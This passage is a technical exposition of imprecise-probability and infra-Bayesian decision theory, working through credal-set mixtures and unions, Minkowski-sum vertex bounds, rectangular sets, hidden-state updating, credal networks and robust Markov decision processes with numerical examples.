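For crisp beliefs, recent work in *domain theory* treats approximation directly. Domain theory is the mathematics computer scientists use to compute with partial information, where a sequence of finite descriptions converges to an object. In *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026) order credal sets so that a smaller set carries more information. They prove that the lower and upper probabilities of an event are *Scott-continuous* functions of the set, which means the bounds never loosen as the set shrinks and converge to the bounds for the limit.

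The finite descriptions are polytopes that contain the credal set, and the agent finds the lower probability by taking the minimum over the vertices. Because the polytope contains the whole set, this minimum never overestimates the lower probability, as a list of points from inside the set can. Edalat and colleagues claim that such polytopes can approximate convex credal sets on any compact metric space. This is correct for finitely many outcomes, but it can't be right for infinitely many if the polytopes have finitely many vertices. The set of all distributions on an interval contains a point mass for every number in the interval, and each of these would have to be a vertex.

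They extend the continuity result to conditional probability, provided every distribution in the set gives the observation a positive probability. In the notation of the infra-Bayesian update, this condition ensures that P is positive when g = 0. The minimum again occurs at a vertex, as it always does for a ratio of two linear functions on a polytope. For the long-run probabilities of a Markov chain whose transition probabilities lie in intervals, however, checking the vertices gives only an inner estimate, which can miss the true extremes.

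The paper's main numerical example of conditioning contains an error. It uses events that are symmetric about 1/2 and four distributions on [0, 1], two of which, Beta(2, 5) and Beta(5, 2), are mirror images of each other. These two should therefore give the same conditional probability, but the published values are 0.574 and 0.844. Recalculating all four gives a lower bound of 0.217 instead of the published 0.371. The theorem doesn't depend on these numbers.

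The same work derives a formula for Bayes' rule when the agent has only an interval for each input. The posterior probability rises with the prior and with the chance of a true positive, and falls with the chance of a false positive, so two of the eight combinations of endpoints give the exact range. For a disease with a prevalence of 1% to 5%, a test that detects 85% to 95% of cases, and a false-positive rate of 1% to 10%, a positive result means the probability of disease is between 7.9% and 83.3%.

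These results establish convergence but give no rates, so an agent can't use them to determine how many vertices it needs for a given accuracy. They also apply to conditioning each distribution separately, with no b and no off-history value. Aryal and colleagues cite this work as another study of finite representations, but they plan with a-measures instead of ordinary probability distributions.

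## A prior over several imprecise hypotheses

An agent that learns starts with several hypotheses, and each can be an infradistribution. The agent can combine them in two ways. If it gives hypothesis i a prior weight ζᵢ, with weights that add up to 1, its belief is the *mixture*

h(f) = ζ₁h₁(f) + … + ζ_r h_r(f).

If it assigns no weights and assumes the worst about which hypothesis is right, its belief is the *union*

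h(f) = min( h₁(f), …, h_r(f) ).

A union and a mixture of hypotheses have point lists of very different lengths. For a union, the agent joins the hypotheses' lists, so the lengths add. For a mixture, the worst case is an average, weighted by the prior, of one point from each hypothesis, with each point chosen independently. Every combination of points is a candidate for the list, so the lengths multiply. Ten hypotheses with two points each give a union of at most 20 points and a mixture with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates.

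### How many candidates are extreme

Suppose there are three outcomes and each of the ten hypotheses is a credal set with two ends. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change which end of a hypothesis gives the lower expected value, so we can set the third payoff to 0 and plot each bet as a point in the plane. For each hypothesis, the bets with the same expected value at both ends form a line through the origin. Ten such lines cut the plane into at most 20 sectors, and within a sector the worst case always uses the same ten ends. So at most 20 of the 1,024 candidates are extreme.

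More outcomes allow more combinations. Geometers call the set of all sums that take one point from each of several sets their *Minkowski sum*, and a mixture is the Minkowski sum of the hypotheses after each has been scaled by its prior weight. Gritzmann and Sturmfels (1993), in *Minkowski addition of polytopes*, bounded the size of such sums. If the polytopes lie in d dimensions and have N non-parallel edges in total, their sum has at most

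2 [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1) ]

corners, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Segments in general position reach the bound. A credal set over n outcomes has at most n − 1 dimensions, so for ten two-point hypotheses the bound gives:

| Outcomes | Most extreme points in the mixture |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 92 |
| 5 | 260 |
| 6 | 512 |
| 8 | 932 |
| 11 | 1,024 |

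*Tight lower bounds on the number of faces of the Minkowski sum* (Karavelas and Tzanaki, 2011) omits the formula's first term, which would give 18 for three outcomes instead of 20. Hypotheses that aren't crisp can give the mixture more extreme points, because their tie surfaces need not pass through a common point. With three outcomes, ten planes in general position divide the space of bets into 176 regions, so the mixture can have 176 extreme points.

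The last row of the table is a simple example. Under hypothesis i, for i from 1 to 10, either outcome i or outcome 11 is certain to occur, but nothing is known about which. With equal prior weights, the mixture's extreme points give each of the first ten outcomes a probability of 0 or 1/10, in any combination, and give outcome 11 the rest. The mixture is therefore a ten-dimensional cube with 1,024 corners. *f-Vectors of Minkowski Additions of Convex Polytopes* (Fukuda and Weibel, 2007) uses the cube to show how many more vertices a sum can have than its parts, and notes that a d-dimensional cube has only 2d facets. The mixture can thus be described by 20 inequalities, 0 ≤ p(i) ≤ 1/10 for each of the first ten outcomes. The union of the same hypotheses is total ignorance over all eleven outcomes, with eleven extreme points.

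When hypotheses have longer lists, the product of the lengths is still an upper bound, and Fukuda and Weibel prove that d − 1 polytopes in d dimensions can reach it for any d of at least 3. They give each polytope its own direction and one direction shared by all. Changing a bet's payoff along one polytope's own direction changes which of its points is worst without affecting the worst points of the others, so every combination of points, one from each polytope, is worst for some bet. With four outcomes, two hypotheses of 50 points each can therefore give a mixture of 2,500 points.

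For larger numbers of hypotheses the product greatly overstates the length. Sanyal, in *Topological obstructions for vertex numbers of Minkowski sums*, proved that d or more polytopes can't reach the product if each has at least d + 1 corners. Weibel (2010), in *Maximal f-vectors of Minkowski sums of large numbers of polytopes*, then found the exact maximum. In three dimensions it is

2 + sum over pairs of (KᵢKⱼ − 2) − (r − 2) × sum over i of (Kᵢ − 2),

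where Kᵢ is the number of points in hypothesis i. Ten hypotheses over four outcomes with four points each have 1,048,576 combinations, but at most 472 are extreme. In general, Weibel shows that the maximum grows no faster than the total number of points raised to the power d − 1. For a fixed number of outcomes this is polynomial in the number of hypotheses, and Gritzmann and Sturmfels show that the agent can also compute the sum in polynomial time. But when outcomes are whole histories, d is usually large, and neither result helps much.

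Constraint lists have the same problem. Karavelas and Tzanaki quote a tight bound for the sum of two polytopes in three dimensions, which implies that a mixture of two hypotheses with ten inequalities each can need 246 inequalities. *On the hardness of computing intersection, union and Minkowski sum of polytopes* (2008) proves that listing the inequalities of a sum is NP-hard when the agent has only the inequalities of the polytopes being added.

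The Cayley trick, which Karavelas and Tzanaki use in their proofs, relates the union to the mixture. The trick is to label each point with the number of its hypothesis and take all mixtures of the labelled points. For ten two-point hypotheses, this gives a polytope with 20 corners. Ignoring the labels gives the union. Keeping only the mixtures in which label i has total weight ζᵢ gives a slice of the polytope, and this slice is the mixture with prior ζ. The slice has 1,024 corners for every prior that gives all ten hypotheses a positive weight.

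### Updating each hypothesis separately

An agent can keep the 20 points and the ten weights without computing the slice. To answer a query, it finds the lower of two values for each hypothesis and averages the ten results. Appel and Kosoy proved that it can also update in this form.

Let Rᵢ(f) be the raw updated value of f under hypothesis i, and let Pᵢ = Rᵢ(1) − Rᵢ(0) be that hypothesis's normalising factor. If hᵢ′ is the normalised update, then

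Rᵢ(f) = Rᵢ(0) + Pᵢhᵢ′(f).

The raw update of the mixture is the average of the Rᵢ, which is

sum of ζᵢRᵢ(0) + sum of ζᵢPᵢhᵢ′(f).

The first sum doesn't depend on f, so normalising removes it, then divides the second sum by its value at f = 1. The result is a mixture of the updated hypotheses, in which hypothesis i has the weight

ζᵢPᵢ / (ζ₁P₁ + … + ζ_r P_r).

This is Bayes' rule for hypotheses, with Pᵢ in place of the likelihood. If every hypothesis is a single distribution, Pᵢ is the probability of the observation under hypothesis i, and the theorem reduces to the ordinary rule.

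The agent still has 20 points and ten weights after any number of observations. In the example with eleven outcomes, it stores 250 numbers at the start, compared with 12,288 for the expanded list, and each query evaluates 20 points instead of 1,024. The agent can also find the best plan in a continuous range, such as the best way to divide a stake, without the expanded list. It assigns each hypothesis a variable vᵢ, requires vᵢ to be at most the plan's value under either of that hypothesis's points, and maximises the weighted sum of the vᵢ. If payoffs depend linearly on the plan, this is a linear program with 20 inequalities plus those that define the available plans.

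A hypothesis with Pᵢ = 0 has no normalised update of its own, but it doesn't prevent the mixture from having one. If payoffs lie in [0, 1], nothing the agent can do affects the worst case under such a hypothesis, so it drops out. Appel and Kosoy see this as an advantage of a broad prior, since the agent can carry on as long as some hypothesis implies that its choices matter. If payoffs can be negative, dropping the hypothesis may be a mistake. For example, total ignorance about the colour of Ellsberg's ball, updated on "not yellow" with g = 0, has the raw value min( f(red), f(black), 0 ). This is 0 for every bet that can't lose but negative for any bet that can, so an agent that might face losses should keep the raw update of this hypothesis.

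### The urn against a uniform distribution

Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses about the ball. One is the set for Ellsberg's urn, in which red has probability 1/3 and the rest is unknown. The other is the uniform distribution. The uniform distribution is in the urn set, so their union is the urn set. The mixture is narrower, with the probability of black ranging from 1/6 to 1/2 instead of from 0 to 2/3.

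The agent now learns that the ball is not yellow. For g between 0 and 1, the urn set's factor is (1 + 2g)/3, and the uniform distribution's factor is 2/3 for every g.

| g | Factor, urn set | Factor, uniform | New weights | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

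We can check the last row by updating the mixture as a single belief. In the order red, black, yellow, its two extreme points are (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) and (1/3, 1/2, 1/6). With g = 1 they become (1/3, 1/6; 1/2) and (1/3, 1/2; 1/6). Subtracting the smaller b, 1/6, from each b and then dividing every entry by 5/6 gives (0.4, 0.2; 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6; 0). In the worst case, a bet on red is worth 0.4 and a bet on black is worth 0.6, which matches the table.

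The uniform distribution gives bets on red and black the same value, so the choice between them depends only on the urn set. The new weights matter for other choices. Suppose yellow pays nothing, so that g = 0, and the agent chooses between a bet on black and a sure payment of 0.3 if the ball is not yellow. Before the draw, the bet is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.167 and the payment is worth 1/2 × 0.1 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.15, so the agent plans to bet. After the update with the new weights, the bet is worth 1/3, which is more than 0.3, so the agent keeps to its plan. If it had updated both hypotheses but left their weights at 1/2, it would value the bet at 1/4 and take the payment instead.

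### What the factor measures

For a single distribution, g cancels from P. With a set of distributions, which one is worst can depend on what the agent does. If a bet pays well on black and yellow pays 0, the worst-case urn has no black balls, so improving the bet has little effect on the worst-case value. If yellow pays 1, moving probability to yellow no longer hurts the agent, and the worst-case value depends fully on the bet. The factor therefore measures how much a hypothesis's worst-case value depends on what happens after the observation, given the value elsewhere.

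When g = 0, a credal set's factor is the lowest probability that its members assign to the observation, and when g = 1, it is the highest. The urn set's imprecision therefore reduces its weight when g = 0 and increases it when g = 1.

This effect can be large. Let payoffs lie in [0, 1], and suppose one hypothesis is total ignorance about which history will occur. With g = 1, its factor is 1 for every observation, so its weight never falls. A precise hypothesis, by contrast, assigns any long history a tiny probability. Suppose the agent starts with a weight of one in a million on total ignorance and the rest on a precise hypothesis. After a history to which the precise hypothesis assigned a probability of one in a million, the two have almost equal weights. With g = 0, total ignorance has a factor of 0 as soon as the agent excludes any history.

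Neither result is a good measure of how well total ignorance predicted the data, since it made no predictions. Appel's argument for g = 1 was about which distribution within a set should determine the worst case, and it doesn't extend easily to weights across hypotheses. An agent that uses g = 1 as a convention should be wary of including very imprecise hypotheses in its prior, even with small weights. This is less of a problem if the agent uses its actual utility for g, because the factor for total ignorance is then the lowest value of g on any excluded history, which is 0 if any of those histories would have gone as badly as possible.

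### When to expand the mixture

The agent has to compute the extreme points of the mixture to pass its belief to an algorithm that accepts only a single list of points. It may also compute them to save memory. With two outcomes, for example, ten credal sets are ten intervals, but their mixture is one interval with two endpoints.

The agent can do the expansion one hypothesis at a time, removing redundant points at each step, instead of generating every combination at once. This works because each extreme point of a Minkowski sum is a sum of extreme points, one from each hypothesis, and dropping the terms for some hypotheses leaves an extreme point of the smaller sum. For ten two-point credal sets over three outcomes, the first i hypotheses have at most 2i extreme points, so adding the next one produces at most 4i candidates. Over all nine steps, the agent examines at most 180 candidates instead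 of 1,024. With eleven outcomes, the final list can still have 1,024 points, regardless of the order in which the agent works.

Expanding the mixture into a list loses the posterior weights, because different sets of hypotheses can have the same mixture. The agent's decisions stay the same, because the list represents the same functional and the agent can update it like any other list.

### Uncertain prior weights

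The agent may also be unable to justify one set of prior weights. Suppose it only knows that ζ belongs to some credal set Z over the hypotheses. Its belief is then

h(f) = min over ζ in Z of [ ζ₁h₁(f) + … + ζ_r h_r(f) ].

If Z contains a single prior, this is a mixture. If Z contains every prior, it is the union, because the worst prior puts all its weight on the hypothesis with the lowest value.

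Queries still take little computation. The agent computes the ten values hᵢ(f) and treats them as payoffs on a bet about which hypothesis is right. If each weight lies between 0.05 and 0.15, for example, it can use the sorting procedure for interval bounds. An expanded list would have 258,048 candidates, because Z has 252 extreme priors and each can be combined with 1,024 choices of points.

The theorem about posterior weights no longer applies, because the term that normalising removed, the sum of ζᵢRᵢ(0), now depends on which prior in Z is the worst. In Ellsberg's urn, we can describe the credal set as two precise hypotheses, an urn without black balls and an urn without yellow balls, with nothing known about their weights. If the agent ignores the dependence on the worst prior, applies Bayes' rule to every possible prior and then takes the worst case, it is in effect conditioning each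 distribution separately, which made it abandon its plan to bet on black.

To keep to its plans, the agent leaves Z unchanged and makes only the raw update on each hypothesis. This gives the same two points as updating the urn set directly. The first urn's b is 2g/3, which would cancel in a mixture with fixed weights but here affects which urn is worse. To get normalised values, the agent takes the minimum over Z and then applies one shift and one divisor to the combined belief.

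## Repeated coin flips and hidden states: growth over time

When an outcome is a whole history, the number of outcomes grows with how far ahead the agent looks. A coin flipped T times can produce 2ᵀ sequences, so a single distribution written out in full doubles in length with every flip. The number of extreme points can grow much faster than that or stay constant, depending on what the agent assumes about the coin.

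Suppose the agent knows that the coin's *bias*, its probability of heads, is always between 0.4 and 0.6. This leaves open whether the bias can change from one flip to the next. Writers on robust decision-making picture the worst case as the work of an opponent, whom they call nature, and we can distinguish four beliefs by what nature may do:

- In the *two-bias* belief, nature picks 0.4 or 0.6 and keeps it for every flip.
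- In the *fixed-bias* belief, nature picks any number from 0.4 to 0.6 and keeps it.
- In the *preset* belief, nature picks a separate bias for each flip, but makes all its choices before the first one.
- In the *fresh-bias* belief, nature picks each bias after seeing how the earlier flips landed.

Nature has more freedom in each belief than in the one above it, so worst-case values can only fall as we go down the list. The last column of this table gives the value of a bet that pays 1 if the first two flips match:

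| Belief | Extreme points, T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 4 | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bias | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.52 |
| Fixed-bias | infinitely many | infinitely many | infinitely many | 0.50 |
| Preset | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0.48 |
| Fresh-bias | 8 | 128 | 32,768 | 0.40 |

The list of two biases never grows, because a bias determines the probability of every sequence. The agent can store the two biases and, for each, the probability of the flips seen so far and a value of b, instead of writing out the 2ᵀ weights.

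With a fixed bias p, two flips have the distribution

(p², p(1 − p), p(1 − p), (1 − p)²)

over the sequences HH, HT, TH and TT. If we plot the probability of HH against the probability that the first flip is heads, these distributions trace an arc of the parabola p². No point of a parabola lies between two others, so every bias from 0.4 to 0.6 gives an extreme point. Each one also matters to some decision. Take a bet that pays 1 − c on two heads, c on two tails, and nothing if the flips differ. Its expected value is (p − c)² + c(1 − c), which is lowest at p = c and nowhere else.

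The rule for the fixed-bias belief is still short. The agent adds up the payoffs of all sequences with the same number of heads, which turns the expected value into a polynomial in p of degree at most T, and finds its minimum between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent needs a list, it can approximate the arc with equally spaced biases. The slope of the expected value at p is the covariance between the payoff and (K − Tp)/(p(1 − p)), where K is the number of heads. If payoffs lie in [0, 1], their standard deviation is at most 1/2, so the slope is at most half of √(T/(p(1 − p))), or about 1.02√T for these biases. For 100 flips, 104 biases keep the error below 0.01, and four times as many flips require only about twice as many biases for the same error.

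Under the fresh-bias belief, nature makes one choice for every history that ends before the last flip. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵀ⁻¹ = 2ᵀ − 1 such histories. With two extreme choices at each, nature has 2^(2ᵀ − 1) combinations, and every one is an extreme point. To see this, let the agent name a side of the coin for each history and receive 1 whenever the next flip lands on that side. In the worst case, the named side has probability 0.4 every time, and every other distribution in the set gives a higher expected total. Each way of naming the sides has a different combination as its worst case.

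The constraint list for the same belief is far shorter, with 30 inequalities for four flips compared with 32,768 points. Each history needs two inequalities, which keep the probability of that history followed by heads between 0.4 and 0.6 times the probability of the history.

### Building a belief in stages

Appel and Kosoy construct beliefs like the fresh-bias one with an operation called the *semidirect product*. It starts from an infradistribution h over the result x of a first stage, and a kernel K that assigns to each x an infradistribution K(x) over the result y of a second stage. The product values a function of both results at

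(h ⋉ K)(f) = h( x ↦ K(x)( y ↦ f(x, y) ) ).

For each x, the agent finds the worst-case value of the second stage. This gives a function of x alone, and the agent then finds the worst-case value of that function under h.

In the set representation, a point of the product consists of one point of h and, for every x, one point of K(x). If h has N points, each K(x) has k, and x has n possible values, the product has up to N × kⁿ points. For the coin, the second flip turns 2 points into 2 × 2² = 8, the third turns 8 into 8 × 2⁴ = 128, and the fourth turns 128 into 128 × 2⁸ = 32,768.

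The formula also shows how to avoid the list. Let V be the worst-case value of a bet after a given history. At the end, V is the payoff. Before that, nature gives a probability of 0.6 to whichever side leads to the lower value, so

V = 0.6 × (lower of V after heads and V after tails) + 0.4 × (higher of the two).

For the bet on matching flips, V is 0.4 after heads and 0.4 after tails, so it is 0.4 at the start. This method, *backward recursion*, takes one small minimisation per history. Four flips take 15 minimisations, and an arbitrary bet on four flips already has 16 payoffs to read. When the payoff depends only on the total number of heads, histories of the same length with the same number of heads share a value, so T flips take T(T + 1)/2 minimisations instead of 2ᵀ − 1. For 20 flips, this is 210 instead of 1,048,575.

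The order of the stages matters. Consider a bet that pays 1 on HH, 0 on HT, and 1/2 if the first flip is tails. An agent that sees the flips in order values it at 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.44. If the second flip were revealed first, and nature could choose the first flip's bias in response, the same recursion would give 0.40.

Appel and Kosoy also found that if every K(x) is C-additive, a bet that depends only on x has the same value under the product as under h. Without C-additivity, K(x) may assign a constant a value other than itself, so adding a second stage could change the value of a bet that doesn't depend on that stage. C-additive kernels also allow the product to be extended to infinitely many stages.

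### Rectangular sets

An agent with the fresh-bias belief, unlike one facing Ellsberg's urn, can keep to its plans without b terms. Economists call sets of distributions with this property *rectangular*, and Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, worked out when they arise.

A set of distributions is rectangular if it contains every distribution that can be assembled from its members in the following way. The probabilities of the next observation come from any one member. For each possible observation, the conditional distribution of everything afterwards also comes from any member, which can be a different one each time. The fresh-bias belief is rectangular. The fixed-bias belief is not, because we can assemble a distribution with bias 0.4 on the first flip, 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails, and no mixture of fixed biases has these probabilities.

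Epstein and Schneider consider maximin agents who care only about what can still happen and whose priors all give every event a positive probability. They prove that such an agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule. One of their examples, an "ambiguous random walk", moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the probability of moving up can be anywhere in a fixed interval. When that interval is 0.4 to 0.6, the walk is the fresh-bias coin.

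A game with two coin flips illustrates how consistency can fail and how it can hold. If the first flip is tails, the game ends and the agent receives nothing. If it is heads, the agent bets on the second flip and receives 1 for a correct bet on heads or 0.9 for a correct bet on tails.

| Belief | Plan to bet on heads | Plan to bet on tails | Bet on heads, after conditioning | Bet on tails, after conditioning |
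|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-bias | 0.16 | 0.216 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Fresh-bias | 0.16 | 0.144 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

An agent with the fixed-bias belief plans to bet on tails, because a low bias makes heads unlikely on the first flip and tails likely on the second. After conditioning, it bets on heads instead. An agent with the fresh-bias belief plans to bet on heads and still does so after conditioning.

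The recursion explains the difference. Under the fresh-bias belief, raising a plan's value after heads always raises its total value, whatever happens after tails, so the best bet after heads does not depend on g. The infra-Bayesian update still produces b terms here. With a constant g, it leaves four points,

(pq, p(1 − q); (1 − p)g), where p and q are each 0.4 or 0.6,

while separate conditioning leaves two points with b = 0. But both updated beliefs rank all bets on the second flip in the same way, so an agent that only has to choose can condition each prior and forget g.

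An agent can always make its set rectangular by enlarging it. Epstein and Schneider show that every set has a smallest rectangular set containing it, with the same range of probabilities for the next observation after each history. For the two-bias and fixed-bias beliefs, this is the fresh-bias belief. The agent that began with two extreme points then has 2^(2ᵀ − 1) of them, although it can still store the belief as two numbers. But the value of the bet on matching flips falls from 0.52 to 0.40, and the agent can no longer learn about the coin. After a hundred heads, the bias of the next flip still ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. To restore learning, the agent has to let the interval depend on the history, and rectangularity allows any such dependence.

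Enlarging a set can also reverse a choice. In Epstein and Schneider's version of Ellsberg's urn, between 15 and 45 of the 90 balls are black, so a bet on black-or-yellow is worth 2/3 and a bet on red-or-yellow is worth 1/2. Suppose the agent will hear whether the ball is yellow, and we enlarge its set to the smallest one that is rectangular for that news. Black-or-yellow then falls to 4/9, while red-or-yellow stays at 1/2. The agent is now consistent, but it prefers red-or-yellow, the opposite of Ellsberg's choice. Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is problematic here, and recommend their model where people naturally describe their uncertainty one step at a time, as in much of macroeconomics and finance.

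Rectangularity has a counterpart outside sets of priors. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that recursive preferences satisfying the usual dynamic form of monotonicity must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion. Roughly, this means that adding the same utility to every outcome leaves the agent's attitude to ambiguity unchanged. C-additive infradistributions have this property. The entropy-penalised belief is C-additive and satisfies a recursion, although it is not crisp. Applying its formula to the second stage and then to the first gives the same value as applying it once to both.

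### Hidden states

The agent often does not see everything that determines the future. Suppose a machine is either good or worn. In each period, a good machine stays good with probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and a worn one becomes good again with probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The agent sees only whether the machine produces a faulty part, which happens with probability 0.1 if the machine is good and 0.5 if it is worn.

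In each period, the agent revises its belief about the state in two steps. The *prediction step* moves the belief from the old state to the new one. The *observation step* is the raw update on what the agent sees. With a fixed g, the observation step adds no extreme points, so any growth in their number comes from the prediction step.

In the prediction step, nature chooses a transition distribution for every state. With s states and k extreme choices for each, each point has kˢ possible images, so N points can become N × kˢ. For the machine, s and k are both 2, so a naive count gives 4ᵗ points after t periods.

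Start from a machine that is certainly good. The first prediction gives the points (0.8, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.1), with the weight on good first. Now the agent sees a faulty part. With a constant g, the raw update gives

(0.08, 0.10; 0.82g) and (0.09, 0.05; 0.86g).

In the next prediction, nature's four combinations change the weight on good in the first of these points from 0.08 to 0.074, 0.082, 0.094 or 0.102. The total weight stays at 0.18 and b stays at 0.82g, so all four images lie on one line segment, and only its ends can be extreme. The other point also becomes a segment, with a weight on good from 0.077 to 0.096 and a total weight of 0.14. The two segments are parallel because each only moves weight between good and worn. Since only the ends of each segment are needed, the list at most doubles in each period, which gives at most 2ᵗ points instead of 4ᵗ before any test for redundant points.

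For this machine the list grows even more slowly. When g is constant and the starting state is known, b is always g(1 − λ), where λ is the total weight. Since λ and the weight on good determine each point, we can draw the minimal points as a polygon with λ on the horizontal axis. A good machine has both a higher minimum and a higher maximum probability of being good next period than a bad one, so prediction maps the upper edge of the polygon to the new upper edge and the lower edge to the new lower edge, corner by corner. Only the leftmost and rightmost corners can split in two, so the list has at most 2t points after t predictions. For ten periods, the limit is 20 points, compared with 1,024 from doubling and 1,048,576 from the naive count.

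Such savings can shrink as the number of states grows. The images of a single point m form a mixture of the s transition sets, with m's weights in place of prior weights, so the bound of Gritzmann and Sturmfels applies. If each state has two choices, at most 6 of the 8 images are extreme with three states, and up to 1,022 of the 1,024 can be extreme with ten.

The agent can avoid the point list by storing its observations and working backward through them for each query. For each period and state, it finds the transition distribution with the lowest expected value, using g as the value wherever the observation would have differed from the stored one. With s states, a query after t periods takes s × t small minimisations. Ten states and a hundred observations therefore take 1,000 minimisations, however long the point list would have been.

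An alternative that needs less storage is to condition each point separately. With two states this always leaves an interval, here a probability of good between 0.444 and 0.643, so the agent never stores more than two numbers. But the agent loses consistency. Suppose it receives nothing if the part is sound, and otherwise can bet that the machine is good, for a payoff of 1, or worn, for a payoff of 1.4. Before the agent sees the part, the plan to bet on good is worth 0.08 and the plan to bet on worn is worth 0.07. After it conditions on a defective part, the bets are worth 0.444 and 0.5, so it switches to worn. Nature chooses each transition knowing the state, so the belief is rectangular for someone who can see the states, but not for an agent that sees only the parts.

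### Independence in credal networks

The difference between the preset and fresh-bias coins also affects what a computer can do with larger models. In a *credal network*, arrows run from each variable to the ones it directly influences, and each variable has a credal set for every combination of its parents' values. To combine these local sets into a joint belief, the agent must choose a definition of independence.

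*Strong independence* requires every extreme point of the joint set to satisfy the ordinary independence conditions, as in the preset coin. *Epistemic irrelevance* only requires that learning one variable does not change the agent's credal set for the other. *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets* (2010) points out that this condition is weaker than strong independence and can hold in only one direction. With the fresh-bias coin, for example, the bias of the second flip ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 whatever the first flip was. But once the agent learns that the second flip was heads, the probability that the first was heads ranges from 4/13 to 9/13, because the second flip's bias may depend on the first result.

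*On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) proves that in a network shaped like a hidden Markov model (a chain of hidden states, each with its own observation), strong independence and epistemic irrelevance give the same bounds for the most common query, the last state given the observations. A 2010 algorithm designed for trees under epistemic irrelevance therefore also gives exact bounds for this query under strong independence. The backward recursion suggests that the bounds agree because nature's best choice depends only on the current state and the time, so nature gains nothing from seeing the earlier history. In the bet on matching coin flips, however, nature's best choice for the second flip depends on the first.

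Exact inference becomes hard in only slightly more general networks. In a *singly connected* network, at most one path joins any two variables if we ignore the direction of the arrows. The 2013 work proves that finding exact bounds on a posterior probability in these networks is NP-hard under either assumption, even when each variable has only three values. De Campos and Cozman had proved a hardness result for these networks under strong independence in 2005. Approximation can be easier. Under strong independence, a 2012 algorithm comes within any chosen error in polynomial time if the variables have a bounded number of values and the network is close enough to a tree.

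### Robust decision processes

In a *Markov decision process*, an agent repeatedly observes the state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A *robust* decision process replaces the transition probabilities with a set of possible ones, and the agent maximises its worst-case total reward. A discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards.

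If the set can be any convex set, even evaluating a single policy is NP-hard. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves this with a network of nodes and arrows. The agent has no choices. It moves at random along the arrows and receives 1 each time it visits its starting node. Nature picks the probabilities to keep the agent away from that node for as long as possible, but the probabilities of the arrows into each node must add up to 1. The average time between visits then cannot exceed the number of nodes. The reward reaches its lowest conceivable value only if every round trip takes exactly that long, which is possible only if some loop passes through every node once. Deciding whether a network has such a loop is a standard NP-hard problem.

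The condition on incoming arrows links nature's choices at different nodes. If nature could choose separately at each node, the agent could use backward recursion instead. In this field, a set is *s-rectangular* if nature chooses separately for each state, and *sa-rectangular* if it chooses separately for each state and action. Grand-Clément shows how both assumptions lead to efficient algorithms. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) describes a more flexible version, *r-rectangular* sets, in which all the transition probabilities are built from r unknown distributions with fixed coefficients. Nature picks each of the r distributions from its own set, so its choices at different states can be linked, yet the agent needs only r minimisations per step.

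Without such structure, approximating the worst case is also NP-hard, according to the same paper. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a proof that finding the best policy is strongly NP-hard for both convex and non-convex sets. Some non-rectangular sets do allow dynamic programming, but *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) finds that they give essentially the same assessment of policies as rectangular sets. Similarly, the recursion for Epstein and Schneider's smallest rectangular sets uses only the range of probabilities for the next step.

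Even with rectangularity, the best policy can be hard to write down. Grand-Clément describes a process with two states, two actions and integer constraints in which the best stationary policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1. This number is irrational, so an agent that stores probabilities as fractions can only approximate it.

His simplest example shows what an agent gains when nature must commit to a choice. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and the other action reverses these probabilities. Both states lead back to the start, and only the good one gives a reward. Nature fixes p at 0 or 1. A policy that ignores the past can do no better than choose at random, which has value 2.37 when γ = 0.9. A policy that chooses at random once, then keeps that action if it led to the good state and otherwise switches to the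 other action permanently, has value 4.29.

This advantage depends on excluding values of p between 0 and 1. If nature can also fix p at 1/2, both actions lead to the good state half the time, the agent has nothing to learn, and the value returns to 2.37. Adding mixtures of the distributions in a credal set over histories never changes the worst case, but adding mixtures of one-step probabilities can. The distribution for p = 1/2 on every visit is not a mixture of the distributions for p = 0 and p = 1, for the same reason that a fixed bias of 0.5 is not a mixture of fixed biases of 0.4 and 0.6.

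When the agent cannot see the state, it matters even in rectangular models whether nature chooses once at the start or again at each step. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two cases with a delivery drone. A dented blade causes an unknown drift that stays the same throughout the flight, while wind causes a drift that keeps changing. Earlier work by Iyengar shows that the two cases have the same value in sa-rectangular processes with visible states. The agent needs no memory there, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice. Under partial observability the agent does use memory, and nature can gain by basing its choices on what has happened so far. In one small sa-rectangular example, the agent can guarantee 66⅔ if nature commits itself at the start but only 65½ if nature can choose again at each step.

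The value the agent can guarantee also depends on who moves first. In a non-rectangular example with visible states, the agent can guarantee 150 if nature moves first, but only 30 if nature sees the agent's action before choosing. Bovy and colleagues prove that optimal policies exist for any finite horizon. They leave open whether the corresponding game has an equilibrium when the horizon is infinite.

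### Infra-Bayesian processes and learning

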